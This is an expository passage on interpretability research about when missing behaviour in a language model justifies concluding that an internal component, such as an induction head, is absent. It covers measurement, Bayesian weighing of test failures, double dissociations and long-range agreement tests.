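# Inferring absent internal components in language models from missing behaviour

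## What it means to say a model lacks a component

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Researchers look inside these models for components, meaning any identifiable internal parts, and for circuits, meaning sets of components that together carry out one computation. Sometimes they instead observe that a model fails to do something and infer that it lacks a component. For example, a researcher gives a model a text that contains A followed by B, then some unrelated material, then A again. Many models would now predict B, but this one predicts something else, so the researcher concludes that it has no induction head, the component that normally completes such repetitions.

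That conclusion may well be true, but the failure alone does not establish it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, says that behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present, and that verifying an absence requires examining the internals. A component is also different from a capability. A model might repeat A B by some other mechanism, or it might contain a working induction head whose effect never reaches the output. Understanding how that could happen requires a rough picture of what the network consists of.

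### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. A standard layer has a set of attention heads and a small network called an MLP. The attention heads run in parallel and carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The MLP works on each position separately. Both parts read the vector at a position and add their result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a shared channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer writes into it stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. After the last layer,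 the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

In an attention head, one set of weights determines which positions the head draws on, and another determines what it carries over from them. With the first set, the head computes a query from the current position and a key from each position up to and including the current one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention its position gets, and the shares add up to 1.

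Language models are trained to predict the next token. If the model gives probability *p* to the actual next token, the loss at that position is −log *p*. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, without anyone specifying what each attention head should do. Researchers often save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and can examine them later to find out what the network contained when each copy was saved.

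### The induction circuit

Given the invented sequence *kestrel amber tin oak kestrel*, with each word assumed to be a single token, many models would predict *amber* next, even though *amber* isn't especially likely to follow *kestrel* in English. Elhage and colleagues worked out how models do this by studying the weights of small two-layer models with attention heads and no MLPs.

A previous-token head in an early layer performs the first step. At every position, it records which token came just before. The vector at position 2 now holds both *amber* and the information that the previous token was *kestrel*. The vector at position 3 records that the previous token was *amber*, and the vector at position 4 records that it was *tin*.

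The induction head, in a later layer, performs the second step. At position 5, its query comes from the current token, *kestrel*, while its keys come almost entirely from those marks rather than from the tokens that carry them. The query therefore best matches the key at position 2. The head attends to that position, where the token is *amber*, and raises the logit of *amber* as the next token. Because the second head uses the first head's output, an ordinary one-layer model cannot contain the circuit.

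The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so random sequences are a good test. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as any head that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). The definition is behavioural because reading mechanisms off the weights is much harder in large models with MLPs. It also allows for other mechanisms. The paper reports evidence of a second one in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which an earlier head copies the position of the previous *kestrel* and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. A researcher who searched GPT-2 only for previous-token heads could miss this mechanism.

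In ordinary prose the circuit leaves a behavioural signature, a pattern in the outputs that we expect only if the component is present and working. The pattern includes mistakes. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the short stretch of early training in which induction heads form. Afterwards the model was better at finishing the name *Dursleys*, which had already occurred several times, but worse at predicting the first *Mrs Potter*, because both earlier instances of *Mrs* had been followed by *Dursley*.

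### Two measurements

The usual measure of the attention half of the definition is the prefix-matching score. The researcher draws *s* random tokens, writes them out once, and then repeats them up to the second-to-last. For a head *h*, let $A^{h}_{t,u}$ be the share of its attention that goes from position *t* to position *u*. In the version that Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, use, the score is

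$$\text{PM}(h) = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A^{h}_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

Position *s + i* holds the second copy of the *i*-th token. The first copy is at position *i*, so an induction head at position *s + i* should attend to position *i + 1*, which holds the token that followed the first copy.

With *s* = 4 the sequence could be *kestrel amber tin oak kestrel amber tin*. The three terms are the attention from position 5 to position 2, from 6 to 3, and from 7 to 4. If a head gives these 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention, its score is 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would give them 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7, for a score of about 0.17. This score is high for a head that matches nothing because the example is so short. With the 50 random tokens that researchers commonly use, spreading attention evenly gives a score of about 0.014.

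The prefix-matching score measures only attention, so a head can score high on it and still copy weakly. Olsson and colleagues describe two heads in a 40-layer model that both meet their definition of an induction head. One copies text literally and has a prefix-matching score of 0.75 and a copying score of 0.89, on a scale from −1 to 1. The other helps with translation between English, French and German, and has a higher prefix-matching score (0.85) but a much lower copying score (0.20).

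A second measurement concerns the whole model. The token-loss difference is the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts:

$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

A positive value means that the model predicts better when it has more preceding text. Olsson and colleagues introduced this quantity as a measure of in-context learning, which is improvement at a task from material in the prompt, with no change to the weights. They usually subtracted in the opposite order, which reverses the sign. In their models with more than one layer, the difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) while the induction heads were forming. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the correct token gets, on a geometric average, about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

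A token-loss difference near zero is weak evidence that a model cannot learn in context, though a researcher might infer this and then conclude that the model has no induction heads. In-context learning more often refers to picking up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, and the token-loss difference tracks this ability poorly. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) showed this in 12 models by replacing the outputs of selected heads with an average value. In the larger models, removing induction heads changed the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task, but removing function-vector heads had the larger effect on accuracy with worked examples. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the function-vector heads reduced this accuracy about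 as little as removing heads at random.

Şahin and colleagues came to a similar view by changing the training. They trained a one-billion-parameter model, excluding from the loss every position where an earlier pair of tokens gave away the next token (31.7% of all positions). The model's token-loss difference got worse over training, but it scored 19.5% on 34 abstractive tasks, whose answers do not normally appear in the prompt (*Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:*), compared with 20.6% for an ordinarily trained model. The token-loss difference therefore mostly measures copying, which makes it informative about induction heads but much less so about learning from the prompt in general.

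### Four states behind one failure

Elhage and colleagues mention that models learn the pair *Barack Obama* simply from which words tend to follow which. If a text introduces a man called *Barack Smith* and much later repeats *Barack*, a working induction head should promote *Smith*. If the model predicts *Obama* instead, the network could be in at least four states.

The circuit may never have formed. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small two-layer models that differed in how much text they processed at a time. Models that processed 16 tokens or fewer formed no induction heads within the billion tokens of training, although the same architecture formed them when given longer stretches. A half-built circuit can also count as never formed. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go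 right for an induction head?*, held parts of a network fixed during training on synthetic data and identified three subcircuits that interact to drive the head's formation. A model could have one or two of them and still answer *Obama*. In any of these cases, nothing in the network raises the logit of *Smith*.

A circuit may also be absent because it formed and later disappeared. In the ordinarily trained model of Şahin and colleagues, 12 of the 128 heads reached prefix-matching scores above 0.8, and many heads' scores peaked early and then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found heads that changed from induction heads into function-vector heads during training, but none that changed in the opposite direction. A model can still copy after such changes. At the end of training, the ordinary model of Şahin and colleagues was still far better at repeating random sequences than the one they had discouraged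 from copying, presumably because enough matching heads remained.

Whole behaviours can also fade during training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) trained models on tasks they could solve either from examples in the prompt or from associations stored in their weights. The models' use of the prompt rose, peaked and then disappeared as they came to rely on the stored associations, while the training loss kept falling. This happened even when the examples in the prompt were enough to solve the task completely. An earlier study with the same set-up stopped training before the peak, so it could not have detected the decline. An accuracy curve like this one doesn't show whether the circuit behind the behaviour has decayed or is still running but overridden by a stronger mechanism.

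The second possibility is a separate state, in which the component exists but is too weak or other components outweigh it. Other components can outweigh a head because every head adds its contribution to the same stream. Suppose the rest of the model gives *Obama* a logit of 6 and *Smith* a logit of 0, and a working induction head adds 4 to *Smith*. If these were the only two candidates, the head would raise the probability of *Smith* from about 0.25% to about 12%. The model would still answer *Obama*, so anyone who recorded only the top answer would see no effect. Aoyama and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they tracked several measures over training. The prefix-matching scores and the average rank of the correct token improved first, and accuracy followed slightly later. Accuracy does not change, for example, when the correct token rises from rank 50,257, the bottom of the vocabulary,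 to rank 2.

A head can match prefixes well and still lower the logit of the token it attends to. Six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in Şahin and colleagues' copy-discouraged model did this, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model. Whether such a model "has induction heads" depends on the definition. A definition based on attention alone would include these six heads, but this report also requires copying, so it excludes them.

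Finally, the component may be present and strong enough, and the input may fail to engage it. When an induction head finds no earlier occurrence of the current token, Elhage and colleagues observed, it attends to the first token of the text and does nothing. It may find none where a human reader sees one. In many vocabularies a word with a space before it and the same word without the space are two different tokens. If the first *Barack* follows a space and the second opens a new line, a head that matches strictly has nothing to match. (A looser head might still respond. Şahin and colleagues found that the two versions of *National* have similar vectors in their model, with a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 would mean the same direction.)

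Test design can also make a working component look missing. Olsson and colleagues placed a start-of-sequence token before their random test sequences, and noted that without it some heads that matched prefixes on real text got anomalously low scores. They do not explain the effect. One guess is that these heads need the start token to attend to by default. A test without that token would have recorded these working heads as missing.

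The output is *Obama* in all four states. They differ in what should happen next.

| State | With further training | On new prompts | After small changes to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never formed | The behaviour may appear, probably abruptly, if architecture and data allow it | Repeated sequences fail in every wording | Strengthening or removing existing heads does not help |
| Formed, then lost | More of the same training gives no reason to expect a return | Repeated sequences fail now, but succeeded at an earlier checkpoint | Parts from an earlier checkpoint might restore it |
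| Too weak or outvoted | A slight shift in the balance can flip the answer | Prompts with a weaker competing habit succeed | Strengthening the head, or removing its rival, flips the answer |
| Present but not engaged | The behaviour needs no further training | A prompt that meets the head's conditions succeeds at once | Changes to the head show up only on prompts that engage it |

These expectations follow from the mechanism, but other mechanisms can make them wrong. A model with no induction head might copy in another way, and would then succeed on some prompts, contrary to the first row. The rows also overlap. A head whose attention has declined to half its peak is partly lost, which also makes it easier for other components to outweigh.

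Even so, the differences are large enough to act on. Someone who believes that the component never formed would continue training or change the training data, and would see no point in rewording the prompt, although rewording is enough if the head is merely idle. Someone who relies on the component's absence, for example by assuming that a model will not repeat a password from earlier in its context, takes a much greater risk if the head is idle or outvoted than if it never formed. A user could engage the head by accident, with a different space or a less familiar name.

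## Turning the claim into a prediction and weighing a failure

The claim "this model has no induction head" is too vague to test, because almost any mistake on repetitive text could count as evidence for it. To make it testable, a researcher has to name the component, state the computation it performs, find inputs on which only that computation helps, and say how large the effect should be. The definition of an induction head covers the first two. For the other two, suppose a model is given 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 of them again. It should predict the 25th token next at least 90% of the time if it has working induction heads, and less than 20% of the time if it doesn't.

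These thresholds rest on results from Şahin and colleagues, who ran this test on 1,000 sequences. After 5,000 training steps, their ordinary model was right 93.7% of the time and their copy-discouraged model 13.3%. A third model, trained with the same number of positions excluded from the loss but chosen at random, scored 93.5%, so the low score came from which positions were excluded, not how many. The copy-discouraged model still had a few weak induction heads, so 13.3% is an imperfect guide to how a model with none would score. An ordinary one-layer model, which cannot contain the circuit, would be a better reference. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) proposes the same order of work for research on human cognition: start with a model that certainly lacks something, predict where it will and will not behave like people, then test the prediction.

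The predicted effect also has to be larger than general weakness would produce, since a poor model fails at most things. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) makes this comparison by expressing each decline as an equivalent reduction in model size. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, the models' prefix-matching scores fell to the level of models with half as many parameters. Their loss on ordinary text worsened only as much as it would in a model 1.15 times smaller, so prefix matching was damaged far more than a general decline would explain.

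### Why researchers use random tokens

In natural text, several mechanisms often predict the same token. A model trained on a lot of Java code will complete *public static* with *void* whether or not the phrase occurred earlier in the file. Şahin and colleagues also tested repeated passages from Wikipedia, and their copy-discouraged model improved on these early in training. But its best performance on them was no better than its initial performance on passages that did not repeat, so the improvement reflected better prediction in general. Its accuracy on repeated passages later fell, perhaps because training discouraged repetition.

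Random tokens remove most of this interference, because memorising common phrases from the training data doesn't help a model predict which random token comes next. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) gives a similar reason for using random-token prompts. Olsson and colleagues left out the most and least common tokens, while the *Episodic Memory* paper used the 100 most common English tokens that begin with a space, to avoid splitting words into odd fragments.

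Even with a random sequence, a model may be able to use another strategy. In the 25-token test, the missing token is the only one that has occurred just once, so a model could in principle find it by counting. If every sequence has the same length, a head that always attends 24 positions back will find the right token without matching anything. Scoring every position in the second copy and varying the length would expose both shortcuts. Random text is also unlike anything in the training data, and a working head might fail on it for that reason alone.

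### What one failure is worth

Let *C* mean that the component is present and *F* that the model fails the test. The researcher wants P(*C* | *F*), the probability that the component is present given the failure. Bayes' rule gives it as

$$P(C\mid F)=\frac{P(F\mid C)\,P(C)}{P(F\mid C)\,P(C)+P(F\mid \text{not }C)\,P(\text{not }C)}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. Before the test, the researcher thinks that 80 out of 100 models of this kind have induction heads. Models with the heads fail the test 10% of the time, and models without them fail 90% of the time. Of the 80 models with the heads, 8 will fail. Of the 20 without, 18 will fail. That makes 26 failures, 8 of them from models with the heads. After seeing a model fail, the researcher should therefore lower the probability that it has induction heads from 80% to about 31% (8/26), which makes it more likely than not that the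 heads are absent.

The answer depends heavily on the test, as these invented cases show. All of them start from P(*C*) = 0.8.

| Case | P(*F* given *C*) | P(*F* given not *C*) | P(*C* given *F*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.31 |
| Harder test | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Original test, but many models have a substitute mechanism | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |

A researcher could make the test harder by putting thousands of unrelated tokens between the two copies. Many models with working induction heads would then fail too, so a failure would barely change the estimate. A failure is also weaker evidence of absence if substitute mechanisms are common, because models that lack the component would then often pass. A pass would be less informative too, raising the probability that the component is present to only 0.88 on the original test, instead of 0.97.

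A single failure can settle the matter only if models with the component rarely fail the test. If the probability that the model has the component starts at 0.8, and models with it fail one time in ten, a single failure cannot lower that probability below about 0.29, even if every model without the component fails. For one failure to lower it to 0.05, models with the component would have to fail no more than about once in 76 attempts.

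Running more tests helps a lot if they are independent, meaning that once we know whether the component is present, the result of one test doesn't help us predict the result of another. A second, independent failure on a test as good as the original would lower the probability that the component is present from 0.31 to about 0.05. But if the second test uses the same prompt format with different random tokens, whatever made a working head fail the first time will probably make it fail again. Suppose that, after one failure, models with the component fail again 80% of the time and models without it fail again 95% of the time. The probability then falls only from 0.31 to 0.27.

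The missing start-of-sequence token that Olsson and colleagues noticed is a cause of this kind. Testing a thousand more sequences without the token would have given a very precise failure rate, but it wouldn't have made any other explanation of the failure less likely. A better second test would change the format, the tokens, the distance between the copies or the way of scoring the answer, depending on which other explanation worries the researcher most.

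### Absence of evidence

A failure always counts at least slightly against the component if a pass would have counted for it. If a pass is more probable when the component is present than when it is absent, a failure must be less probable when it is present, because the probabilities of passing and failing add up to 1 in each case. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which people often raise against arguments of this kind, is therefore false as a general rule. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) examined the slogan in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* using likelihood ratios, which compare how probable an observation is under two hypotheses.

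The slogan is right, however, that a failure can be nearly useless as evidence even when a pass would have been very informative. Sober's main example uses fossils of intermediate forms to test whether two species share an ancestor. Suppose (these numbers are again invented) that a brief dig has a 1% chance of turning up such a fossil if the species share an ancestor, and a 0.01% chance of a misleading find if they don't. A find would favour common ancestry by 100 to 1, but an empty dig would favour separate ancestry by only about 1.01 to 1. Similarly, if models with the component almost never pass a test, failing it is only weak evidence that a model lacks the component.

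Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failing a test of some competence always shows that the model lacks it. They observe that researchers readily doubt whether a good score shows real competence in a language model, but rarely doubt that a bad score shows its absence. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) holds that we can still have reason to attribute a capacity after a failure if some other explanation of the failure is better than absence. That seems right to me only with a condition attached,

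 namely that the researcher named the other explanation before the test or can check it afterwards. Someone who is free to invent a new excuse after every failure can defend any component.

### Failing one task and passing another

Psychologists who study brain injuries have long used lost abilities to infer which parts are damaged. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes Hans-Lukas Teuber's 1955 discussion of this reasoning. Damage to both temporal lobes impairs visual discrimination. If the same patient can still tell objects apart by touch, the result is a single dissociation, in which one ability fails and another survives. Teuber warned that vision might simply be more vulnerable to the damage, so the result does not establish that the damaged region serves vision and not touch. Karl Lashley's experiments on rats show how this can happen. Lesions covering more than 15% of the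 cortex, wherever they were, seriously disturbed the habit of running a complex maze, while the habit for a simpler maze survived lesions of up to 50%. A rat could therefore lose only the complex maze habit without losing a part of the cortex specialised for it.

Teuber therefore also wanted a patient with damage elsewhere who showed the opposite pattern. Together, the two cases form a double dissociation. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) gives an example from reading. One patient, KT, read all regular and invented words correctly, but only 47% of irregular words. Another, WB, read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. Some researchers concluded that people read by two routes, one for stored words and one for spelling rules.

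*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* contains a short proof that such a pattern cannot come from a single process that drives the scores on both tasks, if strengthening that process never lowers either score. If model X beats model Y at copying, the process must be stronger in X. If Y also beats X at arithmetic, the process must be stronger in Y, which contradicts the first conclusion.

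The proof requires each model to outscore the other on one task. Suppose instead that X scores 90% on copying and 80% on arithmetic, while Y scores 30% and 50%. X outscores Y on both tasks, so Y may just have less of some resource that copying needs more of than arithmetic does. The result can still look like a double dissociation, because X is better at copying than at arithmetic and Y is the reverse. Bullinaria calls this a "resource artefact".

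Even a genuine double dissociation doesn't show that the two tasks use separate systems. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, points out that one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, although everyone digests both with the same system apart from some small chemical differences. He also gives the example of writing on a blackboard and picking fruit, which both normally use the right hand and the legs. Someone with an injured right hand can't write on the blackboard but can still pick fruit with the left hand, while someone with injured legs can't pick fruit but can still write from a chair. Similarly, two language models could show opposite failures because they have different substitutes for missing components, even if both tasks normally rely on the same components.

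Simulations have produced similar problems. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, damaged a network that pronounced written words and found a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words. Bullinaria attributes the disagreement with his own results partly to terminology. In his networks without modules, general damage produced only single dissociations once he excluded the effects of very small networks and of word frequency. But when frequency and regularity pulled in opposite directions, even general damage could produce a double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, explain apparent double dissociations in a single-route network as the two tails of a bell curve. Comparing hundreds of models or prompts and reporting the most striking pair risks selecting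 such tails. The method can also miss real divisions. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* examined systematic damage to a simple electrical system and concluded that double dissociations typically would not reveal its modules.

Davies replies that a double dissociation is meant to be evidence for separate modules, not proof of them. It supports separate modules when they explain the results better than the alternatives do, and the simulations have added to the alternatives. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on assumptions that fit people better than language models. Neuropsychologists assume that damage removes parts without adding new ones, and that all healthy people have the same basic arrangement of parts. A model that never formed an induction head may have developed something else during training, so it is not a damaged version of one that did. *Commentary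 on Thomas* warns against applying the standard logic uncritically to developmental disorders, or to any disorders. The second induction mechanism in GPT-2 also suggests that language models do not all share one arrangement.

Networks are better subjects than patients in one respect, because researchers can choose what to damage. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks covered language and formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task they found the 0.1% of MLP neurons that mattered most, replaced the activity of those neurons, and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks from the same domain and 2.5% on tasks from other domains. The pattern held in both directions, and the undamaged models were about equally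 accurate in all four domains, so a difference in difficulty is an unlikely explanation. Researchers can therefore learn something about large language models from dissociations, at least about broad groups of neurons.

Missing behaviour is a less reliable guide to which particular heads are responsible for an impairment. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) compared sets of attention heads whose removal produced a chosen aphasia-like impairment on each of two tasks. The sets often shared more heads across tasks than chance would predict, but removing only the shared heads never produced the impairment on either task. Only one of the 18 sets produced it on both tasks when removed. Two similar failures in the same model may therefore need different explanations.

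### When the prediction itself is wrong

The probability calculation assumes that the researcher has correctly predicted what a model with the component would do. A well-known circuit in GPT-2 small shows how that prediction can be wrong. Given *When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to*, the model predicts *Mary*. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task, known as indirect object identification, and summarised it as a three-step algorithm that finds the names, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the one that remains. Some of the circuit's attention heads detect the repeated name. Inhibition heads use their output to steer attention away from that name, and name-mover heads copy the other name to the output.

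Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote prompts on which this algorithm should fail. If *Mary was happy* comes between the two clauses, both names occur twice, so the algorithm has no name left to output. If *Mary sat on a bench* follows, *Mary* becomes the most repeated name, and a circuit that suppresses the most repeated name should answer *John*.

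They measured the log-probability of *Mary* minus that of *John*, averaged over 200 prompts of each kind. A positive number means the model favours *Mary*, the correct answer.

| Times *Mary* occurs | What the algorithm implies | Full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | *Mary* | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| Twice | No clear answer | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
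| Three times | *John* | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model favoured *Mary* every time. Nainani and colleagues report that it chose *Mary* about 89% of the time when each name occurred twice. The average score, a difference of 2.12, makes *Mary* about 8.3 times as probable as *John*, which also gives *Mary* 89% of their combined probability. The reported figure therefore probably measures the model's confidence, not the share of correct answers.

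The original circuit also favoured *Mary* when run alone, and more strongly than the full model did, but this turned out to be a by-product of the test. To isolate a circuit, researchers replace the signals along all other paths with average values. In the original circuit, only the second *John* had a path into the heads that detect repetition. Those heads therefore received no specific information about the second *Mary*, and the circuit could suppress only *John*. One inhibition head divided its attention about equally between the second *John* and the second *Mary* in the full model, but gave *John* more than twice as much in the isolated circuit.

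To find out how the full model solved the altered prompts, Nainani and colleagues searched for its circuit again. They found the same heads as before, with 10 connections added to the original 110 when *Mary* occurred twice, and 20 when it occurred three times. The new connections carry information about the repeated *Mary* and work against the correct answer, which helps explain why the full model's scores fell. Two of the inhibition heads still attended mostly to the second *John*, which probably helped the model keep favouring *Mary*. The order of the names also affected the score. When each name occurred twice, the model scored 2.83 if *Mary* came first and 1.20 if *John* did. One previous-token head paid about twice as much attention to whichever name came first, but there is still no full account of how the model chooses between two repeated names.

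A researcher who expected any model with the circuit to fail on these prompts would have seen GPT-2 small succeed and concluded that it lacked the circuit, although all of the circuit's heads were present and in use. The prediction was wrong because it came from the three-step summary, which describes the circuit's behaviour on one kind of prompt and leaves out how strongly each head responds and what happens when two names compete for suppression.

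It is safer to try the proposed signature first on a model known to contain the component, using the same kind of prompt as the eventual test. The researcher can then use the measured failure rate for P(*F* | *C*). The induction rule has similar gaps. If *kestrel* was followed once by *amber* and once by *tin*, the rule does not determine which of them an induction head should favour. Drawing each random token only once per copy avoids such conflicts.

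## Ruling out other causes of a long-range failure

In a long-range dependency, the correct output depends on input many tokens back. A model that handles the short version of a task but fails the long one may lack a component that carries information across that distance, or it may fail because of something else that changed, since lengthening a text usually changes other things too. For example, *the key near the cabinets is here* adds three words between the subject and verb of *the key is here*, and one of them is a plural noun that would go with *are*. If a model prefers *are* in the longer sentence, it may have lost the information that *key* is singular, or it may have kept that information and given *cabinets* more weight.

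### Varying one difficulty at a time

To find out whether distance itself causes a failure, a researcher has to keep the task the same and vary, one at a time, the distance, the number of distractors, the nesting and the position in the context. Subject-verb agreement is a suitable task because the answer is always one of two verb forms, while the surrounding text can be almost anything.

Distance and distractors are the easiest causes to confuse. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) uses a template that adds successive phrases like *near the cabinets*, each with a noun of the opposite number to the subject, and notes that people and models generally make more errors as these nouns accumulate. Each phrase also adds three words, so distance increases with the number of distractors. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by using adverbs as filler.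 Some of its sentences have several nouns between subject and verb and no adverbs, while others have a single noun and a string of adverbs.

Nesting means that one dependency opens and closes inside another. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) builds matched pairs such as *the doctors that the lawyer scolded were sleeping* and *the lawyer scolded the doctors that were sleeping*. Both sentences have the same words and only the first is nested, but *doctors* is also further from *were sleeping* in the first. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) lengthens the inner dependency of already nested sentences by adding words like *who lived long ago*. This mostly changes distance, although the added words form another clause.

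To test whether position causes the failure, the researcher puts the same passage at the beginning, middle or end of a long document, which keeps the gap between subject and verb constant. If the model fails only near the end, training on shorter texts may be the cause.

All of these comparisons need a short-range control, meaning the same task with a small gap. If a model fails the control, distance cannot explain the problem. The control can also be too easy, because when the subject is right next to the verb, a model can succeed just by knowing which words tend to follow each other. The long-range test may then be the first to require anything more. Putting a few neutral words between the subject and verb in the control helps prevent this.

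Suppose the control is *The boys say that the farmer quietly calmly and happily watches*, and the model has to choose between *watches* and *watch*. There are four ways to make it harder:

- **Longer gap:** forty neutral words replace the four.
- **Competing noun:** *near the tall fathers* replaces *quietly calmly and happily*.
- **Nesting:** *The boys that the farmer* replaces *The boys say that the farmer*, so *boys* is still waiting for its verb.
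- **Late position:** two thousand words of unrelated text come before the control sentence.

The table shows invented accuracies for five models. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Control | Longer gap | Competing noun | Nesting | Late position | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 57% | 97% | 96% | 97% | Retrieval weakens with distance |
| B | 98% | 97% | 55% | 96% | 98% | The nearest noun outweighs the subject |
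| C | 97% | 96% | 96% | 31% | 97% | The model confuses two open dependencies |
| D | 98% | 97% | 96% | 97% | 58% | Late positions cause trouble at any distance |
| E | 54% | 52% | 55% | 50% | 53% | The model cannot do the task, or the test does not engage the ability |

Only model A's results suggest that it lacks something specifically long-range. A model with no information about the subject would be right about half the time, so model C's much lower score of 31% means that something is pushing it towards the wrong answer. Real results are usually less tidy, and two difficulties may cause errors only in combination, so some pairs of changes are worth testing too.

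### Scoring more than right and wrong

Asking a model to continue the sentence freely is a poor test, as *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out, because many verbs would be grammatical. It is better to compare the probabilities of two forms of the same verb. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, do this in two ways. For accuracy, they count a sentence as correct if the right form is more probable than the wrong one. They also calculate a graded score:

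$$\text{success-probability}=\frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{correct}}+p_{\text{wrong}}}$$

If a model gives *watches* a probability of 0.03 and *watch* 0.02, the score is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.02) = 0.6, even though neither word is likely. Suppose the score falls from 0.90 to 0.70, 0.55 and 0.45 as the gap grows from 5 words to 10, 20 and 40. The score shows a steady decline, but marking each answer right or wrong would show three correct answers and then a sudden failure. If a task has no obvious wrong alternative, the rank of the correct token among all tokens can replace the score.

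A graded score can also reveal interference that accuracy misses. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) measured surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability, in eleven transformers with up to 4 billion parameters. In sentences like *The slogan on the poster unsurprisingly was designed*, the wrong verb had about 7.2 bits more surprisal than the right one, making it roughly 147 times less probable. Changing *poster* to *posters* reduced the difference by 2.3 bits, but the wrong verb was still about 30 times less probable, so a typical sentence would count as correct in both versions.

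Average accuracy can hide a default preference for one verb form. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) followed Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters through training and scored each kind of sentence separately. At first the models nearly always preferred *is* to *are*, so their accuracy was high on singular subjects and low on plural ones. They then began to match the verb to the noun just before it, which lowered their accuracy on singular subjects followed by a plural noun. Later they improved on every kind of sentence. The average accuracy showed only a gradual rise.

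One safeguard is to score sentences in pairs. *Learning from Context* (2026) changes only the subject of *The key near the cabinets is still here*, from *key* to *keys*, and counts a success only if the model prefers the right verb in both sentences. A model that always prefers *is* would get half the individual sentences right but none of the pairs.

### The nested-agreement dispute

The best-known argument over a long-range failure began with recurrent networks, which most language models used before transformers. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size internal state, without looking back at earlier tokens. The LSTM, a common type, has gates that control what the state keeps.

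In earlier work, Lakretz and others found that an English LSTM relied on just 2 of its 1,300 units to carry a subject's number over a long gap, one for singular and one for plural. Setting either unit to zero reduced accuracy on long-distance agreement towards chance for subjects of that number, but left short-distance agreement intact. Other units also held number, but they switched whenever a new noun or verb appeared. In their 2020 paper, Lakretz and colleagues found a similar arrangement in 20 Italian LSTMs. On sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun before the verb, removing the two most important units lowered average accuracy to chance. Removing more lowered it to around 10%, because the networks fell back on a default preference for the singular.

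With so few units, the network should be able to carry only one subject's number over a long gap at a time. In *The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters*, the long-range units hold the number of *boy* until *knows*. Only the short-range units are left to hold the number of *farmer*, and *fathers* overwrites it before the network reaches *watches*. The researchers therefore predicted that the network would fail on the embedded verb, *watches*, but only if both dependencies were long and open at the same time.

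They tested this with four types of sentence, generating 4,096 examples of each. The English versions below show the structure.

| Structure | Example | Prediction for the embedded verb | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, successive | *The son says that the boy loves* | Good | Almost no errors |
| Long, successive | *The son says that the friend next to the boy knows* | Good | Almost no errors |
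| Short, nested | *The son that the boy observes avoids* | No firm prediction | Many errors when the subjects differed in number, but better than chance |
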